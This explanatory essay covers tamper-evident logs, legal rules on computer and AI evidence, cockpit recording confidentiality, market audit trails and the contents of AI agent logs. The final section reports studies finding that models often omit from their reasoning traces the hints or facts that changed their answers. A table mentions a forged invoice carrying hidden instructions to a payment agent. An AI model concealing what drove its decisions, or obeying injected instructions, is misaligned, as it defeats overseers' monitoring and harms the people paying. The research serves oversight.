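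Checking the hashes also won't reveal that the end of the log was removed. If somebody deletes entry 3, the remaining hashes, 483 and 624, are still correct. A reader would see an invoice and a lookup but no payment, as though the agent had stopped there. The last entries could also be missing by accident, since a program that crashes may never write them.

The most serious weakness is that the company controls the whole log. An employee who can edit entry 2 can usually also run the program that computes the hashes. In the example, the employee would replace 624 and 260 with 018 and 026, and the log would then pass every internal check. A long log takes little more effort, because an ordinary computer can compute millions of hashes per second. On its own, the chain therefore helps protect against accidental damage, outsiders, and employees who can reach the stored entries but not the software.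 It offers little protection against the system's owner, whom the real supplier would have most reason to suspect.

### Copies outside the company's control

One remedy is to send the latest hash to somebody else. If an auditor received the hash 260 and the number of entries, three, soon after the payment, the company could no longer substitute a chain that ended in 026. Nor could it cut the log off after entry 2. The auditor would not need to see any invoices, because with a proper hash function nobody can work back from the hash to a long and varied text. (A four-digit account number is a different matter, since an auditor could simply try all 10,000.)

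A hash protects the entries only once it has left the company. If the company sends one every hour, an employee has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. Hourly hashes still give good protection when fraud takes weeks to surface. In the invoice case, the auditor would have received about 500 of them between the payment and the supplier's letter, each dependent on the original entries.

A timestamping service similarly takes a hash, adds the time and signs the two together with its own cryptographic key. The signature shows that the data existed in that form by that time, but not when the logged events took place. Some services have also taken steps to show that they have not backdated timestamps themselves. From 1995, the company Surety published a weekly hash covering its customers' timestamps in the small advertisements of the *New York Times*. If Surety had later changed a timestamp,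 the recomputed hash would not have matched the one printed in every copy of the newspaper.

Even with outside hashes, a company could keep two versions of a log from the beginning, get timestamps for both, and later produce whichever suited it. An auditor could prevent this by accepting only one sequence of hashes for each agent, unless the company could go to a second auditor. And if the company loses the log or lets it expire, the auditor cannot reconstruct it from the hashes. A full outside copy would solve that problem, but it would give someone else the company's correspondence and bank details.

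### Horizon

None of these measures would have corrected the British Post Office's accounts. From 1999, the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) says that hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted because of faults in the software.

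One Horizon fault came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. A hash chain would have preserved all four entries exactly as the software wrote them. Somebody had to compare the entries with something outside the system, such as the cash itself or the records of the branch that sent it, to find the error.

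Horizon's records were sometimes altered, however. In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff had been able to insert transactions into branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that in the older version of Horizon these could look like the sub-postmaster's own. So some of the records may have lacked authenticity as well as reliability. A well-kept custody record would have helped with the inserted transactions, but not with the frozen screen.

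Sub-postmasters could rarely prove any of this. In 2010 a court jailed Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, for 15 months over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers blamed Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all the evidence about its faults. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

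### The presumption that computers work

English law made these cases harder to defend. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party to prove that a computer had been working properly before a criminal court could admit a document it had produced. Parliament repealed the section, and the courts returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to EWI, a British body for expert witnesses, if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the burden of proof shifts to the party relying on that software.

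The presumption saves a lot of trouble in ordinary cases, where nobody disputes a phone bill or a bank statement. But a defendant needs evidence of faults to rebut it, and usually has to get that evidence from the system's operator. Restoring section 69 might not have helped Misra much, because the Post Office could have found someone at Fujitsu to say that Horizon was working. A firm duty to disclose known errors would have helped her more.

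In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The consultation ran until 15 April, according to one submission, Mason's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, argued in its response that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date because courts now receive uncertain outputs from statistical models as well as computerised records. After the Horizon inquiry published the first volume of its final report, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform. It added that a fault in the courts' own computer system had caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

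Reform does not seem to have gone beyond consultation. The Ministry of Justice page is now labelled as published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, but its heading is still "Closed call for evidence", which British government departments use before they publish an outcome. Courts in England and Wales therefore appear to still apply the presumption.

The ministry proposed that any change should apply only to evidence generated by software, including AI, and not to evidence that a device merely captures or records. An agent log contains both kinds, since the scaffolding captures payment orders and the model generates judgements about invoices. A court that applied the distinction strictly would have to presume that some entries in the log were accurate and ask for proof of others.

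### Nineteen rulings on accuracy

American federal law also mixes up the authenticity of a record with the reliability of the system behind it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a record by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that this "produces an accurate result". The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to abolish the provision because accuracy is a question of reliability and should not be judged by the low standard for authenticity. The reporter to the committee that drafts the rules agreed that the provision is misplaced but advised keeping it for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

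*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a small study in *Texas Law Review*, found 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the provision. Nearly all concerned data from phones, computers, satellite navigation and other electronics more complicated than scales or blood pressure machines, neither of which appeared in any of the cases. The party presenting the evidence relied on the provision in only two cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned a simpler alternative, testimony from a witness with knowledge of the item.

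Several of these courts had asked for proof of accuracy before accepting a record as authentic. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy. In another case, a witness had used an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to follow missing mail, and an appeals court considered whether she had shown that the device was accurate.

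The essay suggests that abolishing the provision might cause little disruption, since parties have other ways to authenticate the same records. That may well be right, but written opinions don't reliably show how often lawyers use a rule, because parties often agree that a record is authentic, and then no judge writes an opinion about it. Abolition would also remove a check on accuracy, since a witness with knowledge has to explain that the data came from the truck, but not that the truck's system records its position correctly.

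### Proposed Rule 707

A separate proposal, Rule 707, deals with the reliability of AI output. Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert witness in federal court must show that the expert's opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by presenting an AI system's output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. The version of Rule 707 published for comment on 15 August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" presented this way, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

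The response to proposed Rule 707 was mixed. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Grimm and Grossman (2026) wrote to support the rule because so many of the other comments were negative. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) approved of the aim but argued that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem yet to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

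On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now, and rewrote the draft. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and requires notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee reported this to its parent committee's June meeting but did not ask for permission to publish the new draft. The *Texas Law Review* essay puts the earliest possible date for the rule at December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

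The draft would apply to only some uses of an agent log, because it covers output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. It would not apply if the real supplier used the log to show that the agent sent 48,000 euros to the wrong account, because the supplier would not be relying on the model's opinion. It would apply if the company used the first subagent's assessment of the invoice as proof that the forgery was too good to detect. The company would then need to show that the subagent was reliable at spotting forgeries, which a hash chain can't establish.

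The explanatory note to the draft makes the same distinction. A certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity, and the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. The note tells judges to consider, among other things, which records the AI system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company that kept only the subagent's conclusion, without the invoice text and instructions that produced it, would have trouble showing that the conclusion is reliable.

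### Allegations of fabrication

The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are items fabricated with generative AI. The definition includes text, so it could cover an invented agent log. The party challenging an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated. The party presenting it would then have to show that it is more likely authentic than not, which is a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

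The first step protects courts from speculative challenges, but it would be hard for someone who suspects a company of fabricating its own log. The company has the original system, and a convincing fake may contain no obvious errors. A hash held by an outside auditor could provide the missing evidence if it did not match the log produced in court.

The committee has kept this draft in reserve because courts have seen few deepfake cases. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The low number is only weak reassurance because it excludes any deepfakes that went unnoticed.

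The committee scheduled a symposium on both drafts for October 2026, when it was due to meet in Boston (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). The symposium was to consider whether the rules are necessary and how to word them so they stay workable as the technology changes. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the lawyers' group LCJ, asked the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Neither draft has become a rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a party can establish that AI output is authentic by presenting it with a proper certificate, and the other side must raise any objection that the output is unreliable.

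## Who may read each record, and for what purpose

A record is little help to people who cannot read it, as Seema Misra's lawyers found with Horizon. People who are allowed to read a record may still be subject to a use restriction, which limits what they may do with it. For example, an airline might let its training staff study a flight recording but forbid its managers to use it to discipline anyone.

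The table gives the main rules in the United States.

| Record | Who holds it | Who may read it | What they may use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice recording | Investigators, then the aircraft's owner or operator | Investigators and the operator; the public gets only relevant parts of the transcript; a judge may give a litigant more | Finding causes and preventing accidents; lawsuits, if a judge allows it; not FAA penalties |
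| Consolidated Audit Trail | FINRA CAT, for the exchanges and FINRA | The SEC, the exchanges and FINRA | Surveillance, investigation, enforcement and reconstructing market events |
| Evidence in court | The party or public body that collected it | The opposing party, the judge, the jury and usually the public | Proving or disputing a case |

### Cockpit recordings in the United States

Congress set the main rules for cockpit recordings in two sections of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Section 1114 forbids the NTSB to publish any part of a cockpit voice or video recording from an accident it investigates, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. The NTSB does this at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it releases most of its other factual reports. Neither section gives flight data the same protection, presumably because speed and altitude measurements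 reveal less about the crew as people.

The NTSB is also helping India investigate the Air India crash. Under section 1114, it must withhold its records of that work until India issues its final report or until 12 June 2027, two years after the accident, unless India agrees to an earlier release.

In an American lawsuit, each side can normally make the other hand over relevant material, a process called discovery. Section 1154 of *Title 49—Transportation* excludes cockpit recordings from discovery unless a judge agrees. The judge first listens to the recording in private, and can release it only after finding that the available parts of the transcript are not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary for one. The judge must then limit its use to that case and its circulation to people who need it, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. A party can get unpublished parts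 of the transcript only if the recording is unavailable and the request passes a similar test.

The same section bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB applies this ban to its conclusions about the cause of an accident but not to its investigators' factual reports. A jury can therefore learn what the flight data showed but must decide for itself who was at fault.

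FAA regulations also stop the agency from using a voice recording to fine pilots or to suspend or revoke their licences. This rule covers only information from the recorder, so the FAA can still act on other evidence, such as radar data or a witness's account.

A large gap in these protections is the operator's own use of a recording. When the FAA investigates an accident without the NTSB, it takes the recorder and later returns it to the owner or operator, or sometimes to the insurer if the crash damaged it. In its 2026 rule on 25-hour recorders, the FAA said it does not control what operators do with a recorder or its data after that, and it told pilots to raise concerns about this with the operators. An airline could therefore discipline a pilot using a recording that the FAA could not use to penalise that pilot, unless the pilots' union contract prevented this.

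### The international balancing test

Annex 13, the ICAO standard on accident investigations, says that the country in charge of an investigation should not release cockpit recordings, witness statements and certain other records for any purpose other than investigation. It makes an exception if an authority chosen by that country decides that the case for releasing or using a record outweighs the likely domestic and international harm to that investigation and future ones.

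An American judge applying section 1154 has less to decide, because Congress has already made the recording confidential unless a party needs it for a fair trial. Annex 13 leaves more of the decision to the authority in each country, which has to estimate how disclosure now will affect what people say after later accidents.

ICAO's manual on protecting safety information warns that if authorities collect records for safety and others use them for something else, people and organisations may refuse to provide information or be reluctant to cooperate. The Supreme Court of Canada quotes this warning in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022) and then considers how much weight it deserves.

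### The Halifax landing and the Carroll-Byrne case

In March 2015 an Air Canada flight from Toronto hit the ground while trying to land at Halifax in wind and snow, and 25 of the 138 people aboard went to hospital. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2022), some of the passengers sued the airline, its pilots, Airbus (the plane's manufacturer), the airport and others for negligence. Airbus asked for the cockpit voice recording to help in its defence. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, had the only copy and refused to release it. The airline and the pilots supported the refusal.

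Canadian law keeps such recordings confidential by default. A judge can release one if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs that protection. The judge in Nova Scotia listened to the recording in private and ordered its release, with conditions. The pilots could not remember some of what they had said to each other, and the judge found that their communication just before the descent was central to deciding who was liable. The Supreme Court upheld the order seven to two.

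The majority told judges to consider how relevant the recording is, how much it would prove, and whether the parties could get the same evidence elsewhere. Judges must weigh these factors against the effects of disclosure on pilots' privacy and on transport safety. The party that wants the recording must justify its disclosure. Gaps in a pilot's memory are not enough, because every witness has some. The judge must ask how much the missing facts matter to the dispute and whether anyone could supply them another way, for instance if the pilots refreshed their memories with the Board's report.

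That report also helped Airbus, which had not heard the recording. The report referred to the recording many times, and Airbus could use those references to show that the recording mattered. Investigators who explain an accident fully in public will often help litigants in the same way.

The two dissenting judges agreed with much of this test but thought the Nova Scotia judge had misapplied it. In their view, he ordered disclosure because the recording would make the evidence complete, which is a lower standard than necessity. He had also favoured disclosure partly because the passengers were suing as a group and such cases can change companies' behaviour. The majority agreed that this was irrelevant but found that it had not affected the result. The dissenters wanted another judge to decide again because nobody on the Supreme Court had heard the recording. This is a difficulty with the test,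 since an appeal court that has not heard a recording cannot easily tell whether a judge gave it the right weight.

The Board had also asked to explain its objections to the judge without the other parties present, but the majority held that it had no right to do so. A judge may invite a private explanation if the recording is too technical to follow, or if the Board cannot make its argument without revealing the contents, but the Board should normally argue in open court. Otherwise the Board, as the only organisation with a copy, could tell the judge what the recording meant without the other parties being able to reply.

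A judge who releases a recording can set conditions to limit the harm. The Supreme Court of Canada suggested removing irrelevant private conversation, restricting who may listen and requiring promises of confidentiality. The Nova Scotia judge ordered that the recording be destroyed after the legal proceedings ended. Canadian law also bars anyone from using cockpit recordings in proceedings about pilots' discipline or competence. So the passengers could use the Halifax recording in their lawsuit, but nobody could use it in a disciplinary hearing against the pilots.

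IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, still objected, arguing in *Global pilots on AC624 decision* that pilots take part in investigations willingly because they expect trained safety professionals to handle the recordings with discretion.

### Regulators and the Consolidated Audit Trail

Market regulators collect trading data partly to punish misconduct, and they have nothing like the FAA's ban on penalties. The SEC lists surveillance, investigations, enforcement and the reconstruction of market events among the uses of audit trails. SEC staff and regulatory staff at the exchanges and FINRA can all search the CAT. The main restriction on use applies to the exchanges, which are also businesses. Rule 613 forbids them to use CAT data for commercial purposes, except data they reported themselves.

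The 2016 plan for the CAT would have put customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in a central database alongside their trades. The SEC removed these details in stages:

| Date of order | What the SEC allowed the operators to leave out or delete |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social security and tax numbers, dates of birth and account numbers of individuals |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the United States |
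| January 2026 | The same details for foreign individuals, companies and authorised traders; employers' tax numbers; customer details already in the database |

The January 2026 order also made the two earlier exemptions a permanent part of the plan.

Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers without seeing the customer's tax number. Each broker's software converts the number into a coded value, and a separate part of the CAT turns that value into a customer code. The same tax number always gives the same code, so regulators can use the code to group the customer's trades.

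Suppose a customer buys shares in a company through Alder and two other brokers on the day before a takeover announcement. A regulator can see that the same code is attached to all three purchases, but not whether it belongs to the company's finance director or to a retired teacher who was lucky. To find out, the regulator has to ask one of the brokers, for instance through the electronic blue sheets. The SEC acknowledges that regulators have continued to rely on such sources because personal data was removed.

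This arrangement slows regulators down a little but protects privacy. An official who is curious about a neighbour's investments cannot search for the neighbour by name, and has to send a request to get a name, which leaves a record at the broker. The protection is not complete, because someone who knows the dates and sizes of a few of the neighbour's trades might identify the neighbour's code and see the rest.

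Removing names also reduces what a thief could steal. Critics of the CAT have long warned that such a large database would attract hackers. They have some reason to worry, because in 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings and traded on companies' unpublished results. But trading data are valuable even without names, because a thief who copied a large fund's orders might be able to work out its strategy.

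### Davidson v. Atkins

Two investors, Erik Davidson and John Restivo, and a think tank, the National Center for Public Policy Research, sued the SEC in Texas in 2024 to shut down the CAT. *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026), a press release from their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, argues that Congress never authorised the database, that it seizes private financial data in breach of the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, and that it forces people to reveal investment choices and donations of shares that the First Amendment protects.

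The plaintiffs asked the judge to suspend the CAT during the case. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Denying Preliminary Injunction* (2024) acknowledged that some elements favoured them, but refused because suspension would do overwhelming harm to the public, the legal system and the firms that the CAT regulates.

In July 2025 the judge paused the case until 15 January 2026, and the SEC had to report by then on its internal review of the CAT's management, security and costs, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* (2025). The SEC had argued that its planned changes might settle the complaints about privacy and cost, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Wins Pause in Case Challenging Market Surveillance Tool* (2025) reports. A second six-month pause followed. In July 2026 the SEC asked for a third, and the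 plaintiffs objected. The database has kept running throughout.

The plaintiffs' best-known obstacle is *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court ruled that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for records held by their bank. The SEC can argue that records held by a broker are no different. But in 2018 the Court declined to extend that reasoning to long-term records of a mobile phone's location, because they reveal so much about a person's life. The New Civil Liberties Alliance also relies on *Chatrie v. United States*, a June 2026 decision on police collection of phone location data, and argues that the CAT is worse because the government seizes everyone's data first and looks for wrongdoing later.

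Removing names answers only part of this objection. It makes casual snooping harder, but the CAT still collects the trades of people whom nobody suspects, and a regulator can usually get a name by asking a broker. The changes should reasonably satisfy someone who worries mainly about identity theft, but they offer very little to someone who thinks the government needs a reason before it collects a person's records.

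### Why the opposing party must see the evidence

Unlike accident investigators, courts normally require a party that wants to rely on an item to let the other side examine it. In American federal prosecutions, the defence can inspect and copy items the prosecution plans to use at trial. Prosecutors must also disclose evidence that helps the defendant, even if they do not plan to use it. In civil cases, each side can ask to inspect, copy and test the other's relevant documents, data and objects.

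The party presenting an item has little incentive to look for its faults. The Massachusetts laboratory that employed Annie Dookhan had no reason to disclose that she was inventing results. A defendant facing prison for cocaine possession has a strong motive to ask for a second test.

The second test and the custody record can expose different problems. An independent chemist can show the defendant that the bag now contains cocaine, but not that its contents came from the defendant's car. The custody record could show that the bag spent a weekend in an unlocked office. But even if every signature and seal were in order, the record would not show that the first chemist never opened the bag.

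In the forged invoice case, the real supplier's expert would likewise need both the log and its custody record. If the company offered only a summary, the supplier would be in much the same position as Misra.

A judge can limit what opponents see by restricting trade secrets to lawyers and experts, or by ordering a party to black out other customers' bank details. These measures resemble the conditions in the Halifax case, but there Airbus had to justify disclosure, whereas in ordinary litigation the party that wants secrecy usually has to justify it.

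### The argument from candour

Pilots' unions and accident investigators defend the special treatment of cockpit recordings with an argument about candour:

1. Crews speak less freely if others can use a recording against them.
2. Investigators need crews to speak freely.
3. Restrictions on the use of recordings keep crews speaking freely.

If all of this is true, a restriction can be worth having even when it deprives a court or an employer of useful evidence.

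The comments on the 25-hour rule give some support to the claim that recording inhibits speech. Of the 114 submissions the FAA received, 37 raised privacy. Four individuals and the Teamsters union warned that longer recordings would make crews less willing to communicate. They feared that employers would misunderstand conversations and that crews would censor themselves, which could lead to mishaps. More commenters worried about punishment or leaks. Fourteen individuals and a pilots' union raised disciplinary or criminal action, while thirteen individuals and five unions raised misuse of the data. The comments are good evidence of what some pilots fear, but the commenters predicted an effect on speech and did not measure one, and the unions have an interest in limiting what employers can learn.

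The Canadian courts gave this part of the argument little weight. According to AHBL's *SCC hears case on production of on board CVR following TSB investigation*, the Nova Scotia judge found that release would not have a "chilling effect", because pilots are professionals and other countries already release recordings. The Supreme Court accepted that pilots might speak less freely if disclosure became routine, but warned against exaggerating the risk. It doubted that a small chance of disclosure in a future lawsuit would noticeably affect what people say. Neither court had data on how pilots behave.

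Central banking provides better evidence on the effects of exposure, which can make people more careful as well as more guarded. For years the committee that sets American interest rates recorded its meetings, and most members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts had survived, and the Federal Reserve began to publish them with a five-year delay. David Stasavage and Ellen Meade found in 2008 that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. A later study by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members became more conformist but also came better prepared.

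Unlike a central banker, a pilot who keeps quiet about a problem may die as a result. Recording is more likely to inhibit pilots during the quiet hours of a flight, when they might otherwise admit to being tired or criticise the airline's training. A 25-hour recorder captures many more of those hours. Three commenters objected that it would expose crews to scrutiny over earlier, unrelated flights. But investigators cannot always know in advance which flights are unrelated. In the Germanwings case, flight data from the previous flight showed the co-pilot rehearsing the fatal setting.

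Some crews speak candidly even though pilots know that the NTSB publishes relevant parts of recorded cockpit conversations. A few minutes before a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, the first officer talked about how little experience she had of flying in icy conditions. One example cannot show how much other crews leave unsaid. A proper test would be hard to run because researchers would have to listen to recordings of many ordinary flights under different rules, and pilots want to prevent that kind of use.

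Investigators need crews to speak freely in some cases, but not all. Much of what a voice recorder captures, such as engine noise and warning sounds, is the same however guarded the crew is. Candour matters most when investigators want to know why a crew made a mistake, as in the near miss at San Francisco.

Speaking freely in the cockpit may matter more for flying the aircraft than for investigating a crash. Airlines train crews to share information and challenge one another's mistakes, a practice called crew resource management. If a first officer hesitates to correct the captain because they might both have to explain the remark later, the recording could help cause an accident. But the recording would also show if the first officer said nothing. Noticing an error and staying silent might look worse to an investigator or an employer than speaking up, so fear of later scrutiny could also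 encourage crews to speak.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the existing restrictions keep crews speaking freely, because they do not cover the readers pilots fear. The Teamsters and several pilots were worried about employers, but the FAA's rule lets operators use recordings as they wish. The Independent Pilots Association said that other countries use recordings in criminal cases and that American law enforcement had also become involved in accident investigations. The bar on FAA penalties does not protect pilots from employers or law enforcement. Canada's ban on disciplinary use fits the candour argument better, although Canadian courts are willing to release recordings to litigants.

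Pilots would also need to predict how a restriction will apply. The Halifax crew were recorded in 2015, and the courts did not finish deciding who could hear the recording until 2022. The Supreme Court of Canada thought that pilots would feel less inhibited knowing that judges would order disclosure only where clearly necessary. But in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), a case about conversations with psychotherapists, the US Supreme Court refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence case by case, because patients could not know in advance whether their words would stay private. If a restriction is mainly meant to encourage candour, that reasoning is hard to answer, and a fixed rule will work better than a balancing test. However, it will sometimes deprive an injured passenger of the only evidence of what went wrong.

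A few crews may interfere with the recorder if its recordings are poorly protected from disclosure. The usual example is from New Zealand, where the courts let the police have the voice recording from an Ansett New Zealand airliner that crashed near Palmerston North in 1995, killing four people. Some crews may have switched off their recorders in response. The Canadian investigators told the court that they had seen "a number" of cases in which pilots might have erased or overwritten recordings, though they did not know whether anyone had done so deliberately.

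The Supreme Court of Canada did not accept this as a reason for secrecy. It called the idea that professional pilots would deliberately endanger an aircraft implausible and undocumented. It also agreed with an earlier Canadian inquiry that Parliament should not grant a privilege just because people would otherwise break the law. That is sound reasoning for a court, but a regulator designing a recorder still has to consider how people will behave. It may do better to make the recorder hard to switch off.

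### When one record serves safety, enforcement and litigation

Rules that suit one use of a record can make it less useful for another. Investigators trying to prevent the next accident want people to speak openly and will often give up punishment in return. An enforcement agency wants to identify and penalise whoever broke a rule. In a lawsuit, both sides need to see and test the evidence, including parts that embarrass the people who made it.

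If everyone can use the whole record, people may become guarded and the record will contain less. Once a fine or a lawsuit is likely, the organisation holding the record also has a reason to stop sharing it with others who could learn from it. But strict confidentiality can leave injured people unable to prove their case.

Aviation and market regulators reduce the conflict by dividing the information or the work. The NTSB looks for causes and the FAA enforces the rules. Flight data circulate more easily than cockpit voice recordings. The CAT shows regulators what a customer did, while the brokers keep the customer's name until a regulator asks for it. None of these divisions is perfect. The NTSB can give the FAA a recording for the FAA's own safety investigation. If an FAA official hears a pilot admit to skipping a check, that may influence which other evidence the official looks for, even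 if the official never cites the recording.

In the forged invoice case, people would want to use the same log for all these purposes. The company's engineers would want every message, including the finance officer's casual remarks about which suppliers to trust. Its managers might want to use the log to discipline the officer, and the real supplier's lawyers would want to look for evidence of carelessness. The company could promise not to use the log for discipline, which might encourage staff to explain their requests fully, but a court could still order the company to disclose it.

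The company has to make any such promise before the loss. If it tells staff that it keeps the log only to fix faults and then uses it to dismiss the finance officer, other employees will notice and may start to explain unusual payments by phone. The next log will then show what they asked the agent to do but not why.

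## What AI agent logs contain and what the law requires

Software can't log the reason for a payment if staff explain it by phone. Most other gaps in an agent's log arise earlier, when whoever sets up the agent decides which parts of its work to store. US rules list the measurements a modern airliner must record. The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs but has no comparable list for agents.

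### What each part of an agent can record

The scaffolding code around the model can record whatever passes between the model, its tools and the people who use it. The table applies this to the forged invoice.

| What the log records | In the invoice run | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the user's request | The company's payment rules and the finance officer's message | Nobody told the agent to check new accounts |
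| Retrieved content | The full text of the forged invoice | The thief hid instructions to the agent in the invoice |
| Model, version and settings | The model's name, version and degree of randomness | A recent update changed how the model handles bank details |
| Reasoning trace | The text that the first subagent produced before it marked the invoice payable | The subagent noticed the new account and treated it as routine |
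| Tool calls and results | The supplier lookup, the payment order and both replies | The lookup returned an out-of-date account number |
| Checks and approvals | Any rule or person that cleared the payment | A manager approved a screen that showed only the supplier's name |
| Messages between agents | The list of payable invoices that one subagent passed on | The list left out a warning about the account |

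These records may belong to several organisations. The company has the officer's request, the firm that runs the model may have the only full copy of the trace, and the bank has its own record of the payment.

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors include the model's training, its standing instructions and faults in the scaffolding. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious document. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled its inputs. Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

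Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision and action. The first subagent might have overlooked the new account number, or noticed it without connecting it to fraud. It might have recognised the risk and marked the invoice payable anyway because the officer wanted everything paid by the end of the day. Or it might have decided to use the account on the supplier list and copied the wrong one. The payment order would look the same in all four cases. The only items in an activity log that Ezell and colleagues list as helpful for identifying cognitive errors are the reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and details such as timestamps.

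An investigator can test some of these explanations by running the agent again, for example without the deadline. This requires the same model version and settings, and the tools' original replies, since somebody may have corrected the supplier list since then. A model's output also varies from run to run, so one repeat proves little. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record changes to each version and arrange secure access for investigators who need to reconstruct a serious incident.

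Much of this information is usually unavailable. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found no activity logs, system details or information about tools in them. Even a company's own log may omit the state of a tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Full reasoning traces are often missing too, because several providers give customers only a summary.

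### How much the reasoning trace reveals

An investigator would use the reasoning trace like a cockpit voice recording, to find out what the agent took into account. Researchers have measured how often this works by planting hints in a model's prompts and checking whether the trace mentions the hints the model used.

In these tests, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the researchers check whether it acknowledged the hint in its trace. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time (reported in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026).

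Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) found a similar gap between two models on science questions, with rates of 89.4% for the smaller model and 54.3% for the larger.

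Small differences between models mean little, because researchers disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search in the same study found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. An investigator who had only the answers would miss most of these references, which is a good reason to store traces.

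One objection to hint tests is that the models could often have answered without reasoning. The reasoning trace (usually called a chain of thought, or CoT, in technical writing) might then be a justification for an answer the model had already reached, and traces might be more revealing on harder problems. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models difficult medical cases and kept those in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without a trace.

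They then removed one fact about the patient and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. If p₁ is the rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. For example, if the rate falls from 60% to 45%, the fact influenced at least 15 / 60 = 25% of them. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical fact at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence in their traces.

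The method gives a minimum for a large set of answers but cannot show which of them the fact influenced. A company could run the same test on its invoice agent and learn that the agent often doesn't mention changed bank details, but not whether those details affected a particular disputed payment.

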